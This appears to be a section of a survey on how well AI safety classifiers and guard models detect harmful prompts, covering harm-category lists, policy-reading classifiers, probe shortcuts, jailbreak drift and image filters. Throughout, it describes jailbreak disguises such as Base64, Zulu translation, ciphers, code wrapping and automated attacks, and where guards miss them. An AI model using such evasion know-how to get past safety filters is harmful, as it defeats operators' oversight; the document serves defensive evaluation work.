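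Yang and colleagues tested AdaptiveGuard on 1,050 harmful prompts disguised with ten jailbreak methods, including Base64, a simple letter-shifting cipher, translation into Zulu, and role-play templates. It flagged 992 of them as out-of-distribution, or 94.5%, although they report 95.5%. Its precision was 96.8%, which implies that it also flagged about 33 of the 954 ordinary Aegis prompts in the test, or 3.5%. They had set the threshold so that only 1% of the training prompts would exceed it. Even on new prompts from the same dataset, the false-positive rate was more than three times the intended 1%.

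Yang and colleagues updated AdaptiveGuard on one detected jailbreak at a time and measured how many of 50 others of the same type it flagged as unsafe after each update. AdaptiveGuard reached its best result after a median of two updates, compared with four for Llama Guard under the same procedure. The Base64 and Zulu attacks took longer. These runs started from a fresh copy of the model for each attack. AdaptiveGuard's F1 on ordinary Aegis prompts stayed at about 0.85 during them, compared with 0.80 for Llama Guard, which is larger but had not had AdaptiveGuard's initial training on Aegis. In a separate run, a single copy of AdaptiveGuard learned all ten attacks in turn and flagged every test example of each.

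These results are good evidence that a guard can learn a new disguise from a handful of examples, but weaker evidence that it can detect new attacks. The detector had trained on 17,000 jailbreaks, and Yang and colleagues do not report how similar those are to the ten attacks in the test. The update experiments used only the 992 prompts that the detector had already caught, so the 58 it missed contributed nothing to the updates. Most of the disguises also look very different from short English sentences, which is the case where Fang and colleagues' theory is most favourable. None of the ten attacks resembles a new kind of harmful request in ordinary English, which would be much closer to the training data.

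The test also cannot show whether a guard recognizes harmful prompts or only unfamiliar ones, because every out-of-distribution prompt in it was a jailbreak. It included no harmless questions in Zulu or requests for help with a Base64 string. During the updates, "unsafe" was always the correct label for whatever the detector found. In real use, somebody would have to check that label, or the system would learn to block each new group of harmless users within a few messages. A guard that flagged every prompt in Base64 or Zulu would have scored 100% on those two attacks, with no change in its F1 on English prompts.

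## Harm categories fixed in advance

Labelling a prompt as harmful requires a definition of harm, which developers of safety classifiers usually write as a list of categories, such as violence, hate speech and self-harm. The list determines what the classifier learns and how testers mark its answers, so the score is useful mainly to operators who want to catch roughly the same kinds of content.

### From a list of harms to a score

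A fixed list of harms first affects a classifier through its training data. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) introduces a guard model trained on synthetic prompts, which a generator writes from such a list. Broad instructions produce only a few typical examples, so the developers split each harm into subcategories for variety. A harm missing from the list produces no examples. The harmless prompts also come from a list, which has 17 categories of ordinary prompts such as education, programming and health.

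Developers who combine existing datasets have to translate between their lists of harm categories. *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* (2026) found at least ten labeling schemes that do not correspond to one another, from a three-class hate scale to a hierarchy of twelve hazards. In one Hausa dataset, a single "offensive" label covers both hate speech and harassment. The paper maps all the labels onto six categories and describes the mapping as "a documented judgment".

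Test labels involve the same kind of judgment. *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* merged nine datasets and reduced their overlapping categories to 19, then to 15. Three language models then relabeled every sample. All three agreed on both the safety label and the category for 20,133 samples, and human annotators received the disputed conversations.

Commercial filters also cover different lists of harms. *Lost in Localization* (2025) maps the categories of 11 guards onto those of its multilingual benchmark, RabakBench. Microsoft's Azure AI Content Safety has a self-harm category. Google's Model Armor has categories for hate speech, harassment, sexually explicit content and dangerous content, none of which the paper maps to self-harm. Model Armor therefore loses points for a harm outside its list if a tester includes self-harm, but if the tester leaves it out, buyers can't tell from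 the score that the category is missing.

Testers often remove content that is hard to categorize. The comparison of 14 guard models described earlier dropped samples that did not fit its eight categories. *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026), a comparison of 33 filters and monitors, used only clearly harmful and clearly harmless prompts in its main moderation test. Excluding difficult content makes the labels more reliable, but it removes the cases on which operators are most likely to differ.

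### One message under two policies

Suppose a gamer posts instructions for bypassing a game's anti-cheat software to use an aimbot, a program that aims automatically. The post counts as harmless under a general policy that covers only violence, hate and self-harm, but as harmful on a gaming forum that bans help with cheating. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He et al., 2026) gives in-game cheating as an example of a subject that needs its own policy on some sites.

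In a hypothetical test, a classifier receives 1,000 posts. It flags 90 of the 100 threats and hateful posts, 10 of the 100 cheating tips, and 8 of the 800 other posts.

| | General policy | Gaming forum's policy |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful posts | 100 | 200 |
| Detection rate | 90/100 = 90% | 100/200 = 50% |
| False-positive rate | 18/900 = 2% | 8/800 = 1% |
| Precision | 90/108 = 83% | 100/108 = 93% |

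The classifier flagged the same 108 posts in both columns. Under the forum's policy, its detection rate is much lower, but its precision is higher because the ten flags on cheating tips count as correct.

Some policies depend on facts that are missing from the message. *Policy Over Purpose* (2026) audits how language models moderate reclaimed slurs, insults that members of the targeted group use among themselves. One site might ban these words outright, while another allows members of the group to use them. On the second site, the right label depends on whether the writer belongs to the group, which the text may not reveal. A dataset with one label per text cannot represent both policies.

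### How far judges of harm disagree

Automated evaluators can disagree even when they are answering roughly the same question. Jailbreak researchers usually use one to decide whether a model's answer gave the attacker what a harmful question asked for. Mu (2026) compared six of these evaluators with human labels in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*.

Each evaluator defines success differently. HarmBench uses a classifier trained to recognize a specified harmful behavior, and JailbreakBench uses a language model to give one overall verdict. JailbreakRadar can count incomplete or fictionalized help as a success. StrongReject scores refusals as zero and other answers on how convincing and specific they are. JADES splits the question into weighted sub-questions, and JailMeter first extracts the relevant parts of the answer. Mu ran the same language model inside every evaluator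 except HarmBench, which has its own, so that differences would come mainly from the procedures.

The first dataset, JailbreakQR, has 400 question-answer pairs, produced by five attacks on four models. Three people labeled each pair as failed, partially successful or successful. The second, JailMeter-Eva, has 330 answers from GPT-4o mini under eight attacks. It leaves out refusals, and human labelers marked 73 of the answers as successful.

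JADES agreed with the human labels most often, on 92.3% of JailbreakQR and 95.2% of JailMeter-Eva. StrongReject came second, with 89.5% and 93.0%. JailbreakBench had the lowest F1 on JailbreakQR, 0.81 compared with 0.93 for JADES. On JailMeter-Eva, JailbreakBench agreed with the human labels 85.5% of the time, only modestly better than the 78% an evaluator would get by labeling every answer a failure.

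The published rates also let us count the individual errors on JailMeter-Eva. JailbreakBench labeled 85 answers as successes, fairly close to the human count of 73, but humans had labeled only 55 of those as successes. JADES labeled 77 as successes, and 67 of those matched the human labels. The two evaluators must have given different labels to at least 32 of the 330 answers. Their overall success rates, 26% and 23%, are close despite this because missed successes and false ones partly cancel out.

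The human labels are not a perfect standard either. Annotator agreement on JailbreakQR was 0.823, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Mu counted partial successes as successes, but a tester who cared only about complete instructions might count them as failures. Each dataset also came from a team that had built one of the evaluators, so its labels may favor that team's idea of success. That cannot fully explain JADES's lead, because it also came first on the dataset from JailMeter's team. The gaps between evaluators are so large that a difference of a few points between two defenses tested with different evaluators is weak evidence that one defense is better.

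### Classifiers that read a written policy

Operators who disagree about harm could each write their own policy and give it to the classifier. OpenAI released GPT-OSS Safeguard for this purpose in October 2025, in 120b and 20b versions. The model takes the operator's policy and the content as input, generates written reasoning about how the policy applies, and then outputs a label. The operator can change what counts as harmful by editing the policy, without retraining the model.

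OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) describes an internal test that gave models several policies at once. An answer counted as correct only if the model gave the right label under every policy. The larger safeguard model was correct on 46.3% of inputs and the smaller one on 43.6%. The GPT-OSS models they were built from scored about 32%, and GPT-5 Thinking, a much larger general model, scored 43.2%.

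These figures are hard to compare with ordinary accuracy because OpenAI does not report how many policies each input was judged against. If the errors were independent, 46.3% would correspond to about 93% accuracy on each policy with ten policies, or about 86% with five.

OpenAI also found that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labeled examples can outperform GPT-OSS Safeguard. Classifying content against a written policy is also slow and expensive, so in a similar internal system the company uses smaller, faster classifiers to choose which content to assess. This can limit the system to a fixed list of harms again. If the gaming forum adds a rule against cheating but its fast classifier detects only threats and hate, most cheating tips will never reach the model that could apply the new rule.

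#### Tests on unfamiliar policies

Several groups tested policy-reading classifiers on new policies in 2026. In *AdaGuard*, Kazemi Rad, Dai and colleagues (2026) trained a guard model of the same name without 20 content categories, then tested it and other models on policies about those categories. Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard, which were built around fixed lists, had F1 scores of 0.74 and 0.78. The smaller GPT-OSS Safeguard model reached 0.87, AdaGuard reached up to 0.88, and Gemma 4, a general model, scored 0.89. At its highest reasoning setting, GPT-OSS Safeguard took about a minute per example and its F1 fell to 0.78.

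The fixed-list models did worse here but did not fail completely. One possible reason is that the held-out categories came from public safety datasets, so they were new to AdaGuard but not necessarily to the other models. The scoring also combined each input's policies into one verdict, so a model could get the right answer by flagging an input that seemed generally harmful, without applying the rule that the input broke.

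Zhang and colleagues set a harder task, in which the model must name every rule a conversation breaks. They wrote three policies for each of 1,000 conversations. The first has independent rules. The second adds exceptions and conditions, such as a requirement for written consent once a user asks about someone's location data. The third has a similar structure but uses a fictional framework with invented terms, so familiar ideas about harm help little. The table gives the share of conversations for which a model named exactly the right set of rules.

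| | Independent rules | Exceptions and conditions | Invented framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, whole policy | 54.0% | 35.3% | 12.9% |
| GPT-OSS Safeguard 120b, whole policy | 38.6% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| GPT-5.5, one rule at a time | 47.8% | 51.5% | 12.1% |
| GPT-OSS Safeguard 120b, one rule at a time | 46.5% | 42.3% | 8.0% |

GPT-OSS Safeguard improved from 2.0% to 42.3% on policies with exceptions and conditions when the researchers asked about one rule at a time and supplied the related rules. Much of its difficulty therefore came from working through a long document. Neither model did well on the invented framework under either procedure.

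Exact match is a strict standard. The policies grew from an average of 16 rules to 33, and a model that judged each of 33 rules correctly 94% of the time, with independent errors, would get the whole set right 13% of the time. An operator who only needs to know whether to block a conversation could accept less than an exact match. But the average conversation in the test broke between five and seven rules, so the test provides little evidence about how often a guard would block a conversation that broke none.

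Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026), in *LPG*, tested more directly whether a model uses the policy it receives. They took conversations that broke a rule, deleted only that rule from the policy, and asked for a new verdict, which should then have been "safe". Qwen3-4B, a small general-purpose model, changed its verdict to safe in 64% of cases, or 82% when it reasoned first. DynaGuard, a model trained to apply written policies, did so in only 36%.

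DynaGuard mostly answered "safe" when the researchers removed every rule, so it did respond to whether there was a policy. But when some rules were present, it often flagged content that none of them prohibited. Its accuracy also fell from 82% to 74% when the researchers rearranged the rules. Li and colleagues conclude that DynaGuard's specialized training had weakened its ability to reason about policies. They did not run these tests on GPT-OSS Safeguard.

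Training under one policy can have the same effect with images. *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026) trained each model under one of five policy levels and tested it on all five. One model trained at an extreme level learned to label everything safe and scored 0% on the other four levels.

*SingGuard* (2026) attributes this sort of failure to models taking a shortcut from surface patterns to fixed labels. Its developers trained their model on the same content under edited policies, changing the label wherever the edit changed the correct classification. Simply adding policies to the training data may help less. When *UniGuard*'s developers tried it, their model's score rose from 64.8 to 70.3 on a benchmark with policies from the same domain but barely improved on two others.

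### General language models as monitors

Another option is to leave out the list and ask a general language model whether a prompt is harmful. Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn (2025), in *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection*, compared this approach with specialized filters on a benchmark called BELLS. They sorted prompts by harm severity (benign, borderline or harmful) and by adversarial sophistication (direct request or jailbreak). The benchmark has 990 direct prompts, covering 11 harm categories, and more than 5,000 jailbreak versions. Some encode the text, some wrap it in a story, and others come from a language model that repeatedly revises its attack.

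The BELLS score gives half its weight to avoiding false alarms on benign direct prompts, a quarter to detecting harmful direct prompts, and a quarter to detecting harmful jailbreaks. A filter that flagged nothing would therefore score 0.5. Borderline prompts do not affect the score, so a ranking based on it leaves out the cases where policies are most likely to differ.

| System | Type | Direct harm detected | Jailbreaks detected | False-positive rate | BELLS score |
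|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | General | 87% | 87% | 1.5% | 0.93 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | General | 79% | 90% | 6.2% | 0.89 |
| Mistral Large | General | 87% | 64% | 10.6% | 0.83 |
| NeMo | Specialized | 86% | 80% | 18.9% | 0.82 |
| Lakera Guard | Specialized | 67% | 78% | 10.1% | 0.81 |
| LLM Guard | Specialized | 0.2% | 80% | 0.0% | 0.70 |

The headings of the two detection columns in the paper's summary table appear to be swapped, so the columns here follow the paper's results by harm category. The BELLS score is the same either way.

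All six general models scored above all five specialized filters, although Mistral Large's lead over NeMo was well within the margin of error. NeMo also uses a general model, GPT-3.5, with a more elaborate prompt. LLM Guard caught most jailbreaks but almost no plainly worded harmful requests. Mariaccia and colleagues conclude that such filters recognize the form of known attacks and miss the harm. The comparison is harsh on products designed only to find jailbreaks, but it would matter to a buyer who expected one filter to catch both jailbreaks and plainly worded harmful requests.

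The general models also had a list of harms, but it was implicit. They caught every request in the category for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but only 3% to 30% of the requests for "expert advice" that the benchmark labels harmful. Llama Guard 4, a specialized model, caught 47% of the expert-advice requests, although it did worse than the general models in most other categories. Mariaccia and colleagues drew their categories partly from companies' usage policies, which may prohibit things that most people would not call harmful. The prompt asked the models only to classify each request as harmful or benign, so they may have missed the expert-advice requests because they applied a different definition of harm.

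In the successor benchmark, which Waibl and colleagues published in June 2026, specialized filters had caught up with general models on direct requests. A Qwen Guard model detected 94.9% of the harmful prompts and the general model GPT-OSS 120b detected 93.5%, a difference that was not statistically significant. The Qwen Guard model flagged none of the 300 harmless prompts, whereas a Qwen Guard model in the 14-model comparison flagged 46% of the harmless sentences. General models still did better on jailbreaks. When harmless requests appeared in the format of a jailbreak, the median general model flagged 14% of them and the median specialized filter flagged 50%.

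Waibl and colleagues suggest that specialized filters do well where the task is close to a stable list of harms, as in content moderation. However, their own list has changed since the first benchmark. It still has 11 categories, but now includes self-harm and harm to minors, and no longer has one called expert advice. The improvement in specialized filters therefore reflects both newer systems and a different test.

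### Whether a written policy removes the closed list

*Open-Set Recognition in the Age of Vision-Language Models*, by Dimity Miller and colleagues, examines a similar question about images and argues that vision-language models do have a closed set of classes. The user supplies a finite list of class names, called the query set, and the model picks the name whose numerical representation is closest to the image's. An object whose class is not on the list still gets one of the listed names. Many people had assumed that these models had no closed set because they learn from enormous numbers of images with text and a user can ask them to look for any class by typing its name.

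The researchers tested six such classifiers on 50,000 images from 1,000 classes. Each classifier labelled every image twice, once with all 1,000 names available and once with the correct name removed, so that any answer the second time was wrong. The researchers then used a confidence cut-off to separate right answers from wrong ones, but when it was set to keep 95% of the right answers, only about half of the accepted answers were right. They also added nonsense words such as "braxl" to the list as extra options. With 2,500 of these, one classifier made less than half as many errors on images whose name was missing, but its accuracy on the full list fell from 77% to 68%.

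A written policy works much like a query set. Content that breaks no listed rule gets the default label, usually "safe", even if the model has enough knowledge to recognize it as dangerous. RabakBench used its own list of harms as the policy for GPT-OSS Safeguard, so the closed list was in the model's instructions rather than its training.

The comparison has limits, because a rule can be much broader than a name such as "dog". For example, "Do not help anyone injure people" also covers weapons invented later. But a broad rule depends more on how the model interprets harm, as the BELLS prompt did, and two operators with the same rule may want different answers. A more detailed rule makes the intended answer clearer but leaves more cases uncovered.

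A written policy lets an operator fill a gap quickly after somebody notices it. The gaming forum could add its cheating rule in an afternoon. Public benchmarks with general harm categories would still count cheating tips as harmless, so the forum would have to label a sample of its own posts to measure how well the rule works.

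## Harmful inputs of kinds the test left out

Developers usually test a classifier on examples they kept out of training, but these often come from the same datasets as the training examples. The two sets share authors, templates and formatting, which a classifier can learn to recognize without learning much about harm. Several groups have therefore tested classifiers on datasets, jailbreaks and kinds of images that were missing from training. Detection rates on the new material ranged from zero to nearly 100%, depending largely on what was new about it.

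### Recognizing the source instead of the harm

In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) tested classifiers on about 10,000 examples from Mosscap, a dataset of attempts to trick a language model into revealing a secret password. All of the examples count as harmful, and in each one the attempt comes after the same instructions to the model, which give the password as "LIGHTHOUSE". A classifier could get every example right by flagging any text that contains those instructions. This shortcut would miss attempts to extract a different secret from a different assistant.

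Fomin combined 18 public datasets totaling 105,000 samples, 47% of them harmful. The harmful samples included password attempts, plain harmful requests, jailbreaks and prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in an email or other material to hijack an AI system that reads it. He merged the two password datasets, which left 17. Six of these contain only harmful samples and five only harmless ones, so anyone who recognizes one of these 11 datasets knows the label of every sample in it.

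Based on the published counts, a program that knew only which dataset each example came from would be right about 90% of the time if it always guessed that dataset's more common label. If it used the dataset's share of harmful examples as its score, its AUROC would be about 0.97. On a benchmark where every dataset had the same share, its AUROC would be 0.5.

Fomin's own classifiers were linear probes, which are linear classifiers that read a language model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing a text. He first tested the probes with ordinary five-fold cross-validation: shuffle all the samples, split them into five parts, train on four, test on the fifth, and repeat until each part has served as the test. Every dataset then appears in both training and testing. He compared this with leave-one-dataset-out testing, an established method in other areas of machine learning:

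1. Set one dataset aside completely.
2. Train a probe on the other 16.
3. Score every example in the dataset that was set aside.
4. Repeat for each dataset and pool the scores.

With activations from Llama 3.1 8B, the AUROC was 0.996 under cross-validation and 0.912 with the dataset held out. In other words, the probe ranked a harmless example above a harmful one in about 0.4% of pairs under cross-validation and in 8.8% when the dataset was new, or 22 times as often. The datasets' official test splits would not have revealed the problem, since the AUROC on those was 0.997. The gap appeared with all four language models:

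| Language model | AUROC, cross-validation | AUROC, dataset held out | Reported gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.999 | 0.920 | 8.0 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.996 | 0.912 | 8.4 points |
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 0.998 | 0.845 | 15.4 points |
| Qwen 3.5 2B | 0.998 | 0.829 | 16.5 points |

Part of the gap could come from pooling. A different probe scores each held-out dataset, and 0.6 from one probe may not mean the same as 0.6 from another. Accuracy on a single dataset at a fixed threshold doesn't have this problem, and it often fell further. On Mosscap it was 99.5% when the probe had trained on other Mosscap examples and 79.4% when it had not. On the jayavibhav dataset, which is half harmful and half harmless, it fell from 94.5% to 69.1%. On the safeguard dataset, it fell only from 97.9% to 96.7%.

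These differences are hard to predict from the type of harm. AdvBench and HarmBench both consist largely of direct harmful requests, yet the Llama probe caught 91% of AdvBench and 43% of HarmBench when each was held out of training. The same probe caught 99% of InjecAgent, a set of prompt injections in the output of software tools, while the smallest Qwen probe caught 0%. An operator who knew only a probe's average detection rate would have little idea how it would do on a particular new source.

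Datasets with only one label make the shortcut easy, but they do not account for the whole gap. Fomin still found an average accuracy drop of 12.5 points on five datasets with a more useful mix of harmful and harmless samples.

#### Whether the probes use the shortcut

To check whether the datasets were recognizable, Fomin trained another classifier to predict from the activations which dataset each input came from. It was right 89% of the time, and 97% when he first converted the activations into a larger set of features designed to be easier to interpret. Always guessing the largest dataset would have been right 14% of the time.

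This proves that the shortcut was available, but not that the probes relied on it. Fomin looked for features whose weight in the probe shrank sharply or changed sign when he left out one dataset. By that test, 14 of the 50 most heavily weighted features in Llama were shortcuts. However, deleting all 14 changed the AUROC by only 0.1 points, because other features could replace them. He therefore does not claim that the shortcuts cause the gap.

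He also tried seven standard remedies. One trained the classifier against a model that predicted which dataset each sample came from. Another deleted the 16 directions in the activations that best identified the dataset. Three reweighted the training samples, one balanced the harmful and harmless samples, and the last switched off 22 shortcut features in Gemma. Accuracy on held-out datasets changed by between −1.75 and +0.7 points. Fomin did not tune these methods exhaustively, so better settings may exist.

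Deleting the 16 directions gave the worst result, whereas deleting 16 random directions had almost no effect. This suggests that the activations that identify a dataset overlap with those that identify harm. The effect also varied by dataset, with accuracy rising by 21 points on one set of prompt injections and falling by 34 on another.

More varied training data may help more than these remedies. Fomin's probes caught 71% of the requests in AdvBench and HarmBench overall when he left the datasets out of training one at a time, but only 45% when he left out both at once, so that training had no dataset devoted to direct harmful requests. Training on either dataset had evidently helped the probes catch requests from the other. Leaving out both jailbreak datasets at once, rather than one at a time, lowered accuracy only from 71% to 70%, presumably because the two had less in common.

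#### Training on only two datasets

*False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) studied probes trained on far less varied data, with one harmful dataset and one harmless one. These probes were more than 98% accurate on new examples from the same two datasets. On datasets they had not trained on, they caught 0% to 31% of HarmBench and 0.4% to 43% of AdvBench.

Both papers tested probes on Llama 3.1 8B, so their results can be roughly compared. The two-dataset probes caught 15% or 42% of AdvBench, depending on the harmful dataset used in training. Fomin's probe, trained on 16 datasets, caught 91%. The probes also differed in design, so variety in the training data may not explain all of the gap.

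A badly placed threshold can't explain the worst results. One probe on Gemma 3 27B flagged 10% of the harmless prompts in Dolly, an unseen dataset, and none of the harmful ones in HarmBench. Its training data paired harmful questions with harmless instructions, so it may have learned to tell questions from instructions, and HarmBench contains many requests phrased as instructions.

Three further experiments support the same conclusion. In the first, Wang and colleagues used a naive Bayes classifier, which only counts words and short phrases. Its accuracy on new examples from the training datasets was mostly above 95%, so those tests did not require much understanding of harm. In the second, they had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of prompts while keeping the sentence structure, turning "How to make a bomb" into "How to make a bread". The probes still flagged 63% to 92% of the prompts.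 In the third, GPT-4o also rephrased these harmless prompts, and the probes flagged only 0% to 17% of them.

Wang and colleagues conclude that the probes learn surface patterns rather than harm. That fits these probes well, but their training data did little to make them learn anything else. None of the harmless training prompts was deliberately matched to a harmful one, so phrasing alone was enough to tell the two groups apart. Adding harmless prompts phrased like the harmful ones would remove that particular shortcut.

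### Jailbreaks that appear after training

A classifier can also become outdated as people invent new jailbreaks. To measure this, *JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Huang and colleagues, 2025) orders 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts by date, from February to December 2023. The harmless prompts came from a public chatbot's logs. About 900 of the jailbreaks were dated posts from online communities or prompts from those logs.

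The researchers simulated the other 3,000 prompts using archived copies of JailbreakChat, a website where people posted jailbreaks and voted on them. They drew ten jailbreaks a day. On average, half were drawn in proportion to their votes, to represent novices who use whatever is popular, and half in proportion to how quickly they were gaining votes, to represent experienced users who follow the latest trends. The 3,000 prompts used only 76 different jailbreaks, with a different harmful request inserted each time.

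Piet and colleagues trained a detector on the first month of data and then left it unchanged, with its threshold set for a false-positive rate of 0.1%. Over the next nine months, the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5%. It missed 4.2% over the whole period.

Weekly retraining cut misses to 0.3% without new human labels. Each week, the current detector labeled the new prompts, and the researchers trained the next detector on all the data so far, treating those labels as correct. This worked as well as having people label everything. The method depends on new jailbreaks resembling older ones closely enough for the current detector to catch most of them.

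Retraining the detector on its own labels did not help when it started with one week of human labels instead of a month. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the self-trained detector caught 97.5% of jailbreaks, slightly fewer than the 98.0% caught by a detector that never changed. With human labels every week, the detector caught 99.8%. If the first detector makes too many mistakes, later versions can learn them from its labels.

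The dataset's design may also partly explain its slow drift. Popular jailbreaks stay in the simulated stream for months, so a detector that has learned one only has to handle new requests inside it. To test more abrupt change, the researchers used AutoDAN and GCG, two programs that automatically search for text that makes a model comply. The weekly retrained detector had not been trained on prompts from either program, and it caught 9% of the AutoDAN prompts and 12% of the GCG prompts.

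For attacks like these, Piet and colleagues propose what they call active monitoring, which looks at what a prompt does to a model rather than how it is worded:

1. Check the model's response with a moderation tool and continue only if it is harmful.
2. Use a language model to separate the harmful request from the rest of the prompt.
3. Replace the request with ten others, each asking for a different kind of harm, and run the resulting prompts.
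4. Flag the original prompt as a jailbreak if the answers contain at least five kinds of harm.

The last two steps distinguish a general-purpose jailbreak from a single request that the model should have refused. If the model keeps answering the original request, all ten answers contain the same kind of harm, and the prompt is not flagged.

Active monitoring caught 40% of the AutoDAN prompts and 59% of the GCG ones. The first step discarded some of these prompts because they had failed to produce a harmful answer. Among the attacks that succeeded, active monitoring caught 51% of the AutoDAN prompts and 79% of the GCG ones. On the original dataset, it caught 82% of all jailbreaks and 96% of the successful ones, at a false-positive rate of 1%. It is less accurate than the retrained detector on familiar jailbreaks, but it caught three quarters of the jailbreaks that the retrained detector missed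 and that led to harmful answers.

It is also slower, because it needs the model's answer and then ten more. Piet and colleagues suggest using it to find new jailbreaks for human analysts, who could add them to the detector's training data. AdaptiveGuard's check for unfamiliar prompts needs less computation but doesn't establish that the prompts are harmful. In all these experiments, the attackers were unaware of the detector, so the results are weak evidence of how well it would catch jailbreaks designed to get past it.

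### Newly written requests

Besides using new disguises, people can ask for harmful things that benchmark designers did not think of, or present a harmful request as part of an ordinary job. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) compared ten guard models on both sorts of input. Young used 1,300 prompts from public datasets and wrote 145 new ones, many of which presented a harmful aim as academic research or company business.

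All nine models with separately reported results were less accurate on the new prompts. Qwen3Guard 8B, the most accurate on the public prompts, fell from 91.0% on those to 33.8% on the new ones. However, about 38% of the public prompts were harmless, compared with only 7% of the new ones, so a guard model that flags very little would lose accuracy on the new set even if it detected harm equally well in both.

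These effects can be separated because Young also reports each model's overall accuracy on harmful and harmless prompts. The detection rates below, calculated from the reported accuracies, are ranges because the results do not show how each model handled the ten harmless prompts in the new set.

| Guard model | Accuracy, public | Accuracy, new | Detection rate, public | Detection rate, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
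| Qwen3Guard 8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 90–91% | 29–36% |
| WildGuard 7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 84–85% | 37–44% |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | 82–83% | 43–50% |
| Nemotron Safety 8B | 64.8% | 24.1% | 48–49% | 19–26% |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 49–51% | 46–53% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 21–22% | 19–27% |

The drop is real and large for the three most accurate models, but for Llama Guard 3 8B it comes almost entirely from the different mix of prompts. That model's accuracy halved, although it detected roughly a fifth of the harmful prompts in both sets. Young recommends choosing guard models by how well they generalize rather than by overall accuracy, and he singles out Granite Guardian 3.2 5B for having the smallest gap. But a small gap alone doesn't make a model the better choice. Granite Guardian 3.3 8B had one of the larger gaps, yet it detected about as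 many of the new harmful prompts as the 3.2 5B model and far more of the public ones.

The new prompts may also not represent harmful requests in general. Young wrote them in styles he expected to work, and he withheld the detailed templates to prevent misuse. In one example, someone claims to work for a vendor and asks how to get access to the vendor database. A company help desk might want to flag that message, but a general-purpose chatbot might reasonably let it through. The models' low detection rate may therefore partly reflect a different definition of harm. The models misjudged 97% of the 28 prompts with a business framing, the highest error rate of any category.

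Young suggests that some guard models may have been trained on the public prompts, but he acknowledges that his results cannot prove this. Unfamiliar phrasing would produce a similar drop.

### A new kind of image

The same problem affects image classifiers, many of which learned from photographs and now have to screen the output of image generators. In *UnsafeBench*, Qu, Shen and colleagues (2025) tested eight classifiers on about 10,000 images, half from the web and half from a gallery of AI-generated pictures. At least two of the researchers labeled each image as safe or unsafe. The table gives F1 scores on sexual content for the four classifiers that cover it and are built on smaller vision models.

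| Classifier | Web images | AI-generated images |
|---|---|---|
| SD_Filter | 0.833 | 0.727 |
| NSFW_Detector | 0.783 | 0.678 |
| NudeNet | 0.650 | 0.596 |
| MultiHeaded | 0.692 | 0.815 |

MultiHeaded, the only one of the four classifiers trained solely on AI-generated images, did better on them. This is good evidence that the other classifiers scored lower because such images were unfamiliar, not because they are harder in general. The pattern does not hold for every kind of harm. Q16, which was trained on real images, scored lower on AI-generated violence than on real violence (0.612 against 0.693) but much higher on AI-generated shocking content than on real shocking content (0.836 against 0.630).

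Qu and colleagues then looked at the images that the classifiers got wrong. Artistic styles, such as painted nudity, and grids of smaller pictures stood out among the AI-generated ones. To test whether these features caused the errors, the researchers took realistic unsafe images that the classifiers had judged correctly and made versions that looked increasingly like oil paintings, and others that arranged the picture in grids of up to 16 tiles. The classifiers generally became less accurate as either effect grew stronger.

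After the researchers removed versions whose content had changed, only 17 original images remained, so the size of the effect is uncertain. They had also chosen images that the classifiers initially got right, so changing the images could only reduce accuracy. The steady decline in accuracy as the changes grew is more persuasive than the drop itself.

Training on the new kind of image helped. Qu and colleagues fine-tuned LLaVA, a general image-and-text model, on examples from both sources. It reached an F1 of 0.79 on AI-generated images, compared with 0.60 to 0.68 for combinations of the older classifiers. Some of those test images came from the same collection as its training images, which gave it an advantage. But it also generalized, scoring 0.84 across five datasets that it had not trained on.

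### Familiar requests in disguise

The strongest evidence that safety classifiers can handle new attacks comes from *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters* (Xin, Chen and colleagues, 2026). They argue that jailbreak researchers exaggerate the danger by attacking a language model on its own, when a real service often filters both the prompts and the model's responses. They collected 417 harmful prompts from public benchmarks, removed near-duplicates, and paired each one with a harmless prompt on the same topic. For example, they paired a request for a bomb-making tutorial with a request for one on the history of bomb technology.

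The researchers disguised the harmful prompts with ten jailbreak methods and tested the disguised prompts on seven language models and six filters. Some methods rewrite the prompt repeatedly, some hide it in a story or in computer code, and one leads up to it over several turns of conversation. A disguised prompt passed a filter only if the filter missed both the prompt and the model's answer.

Nearly every method was detectable by at least one filter. The best filter was o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, which let through at most 9% of the prompts for any combination of method and language model, and usually less than 5%. Results for other filters varied more. CodeChameleon, which turns a request into an encrypted coding task, got 41% to 81% of its prompts past OpenAI's moderation tool, but no more than 2% past o3.

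Detection by "at least one filter" is a generous standard, because an operator has to choose a filter before knowing which attack will arrive. PromptGuard, one of the six filters, also meets it too easily, since it flagged nearly every jailbreak but also every matched harmless prompt. The main finding holds without PromptGuard because o3 alone supports it, although o3 flagged 14% of the harmless prompts. Llama Guard flagged 6% of the harmless prompts and 96% of the undisguised harmful ones. An operator who ran all the filters except PromptGuard would flag between 14% and 43% of the harmless prompts, depending on how much the filters' mistakes overlap.

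### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement comes from what was new in each test. Xin and colleagues varied how requests were disguised but took the requests from benchmarks that had been public for years, whereas Young changed the requests themselves. A guard model that has learned to recognize requests for bombs or malware can often recognize them in disguise, but this does not help it with a request whose harm depends on an unfamiliar business setting.

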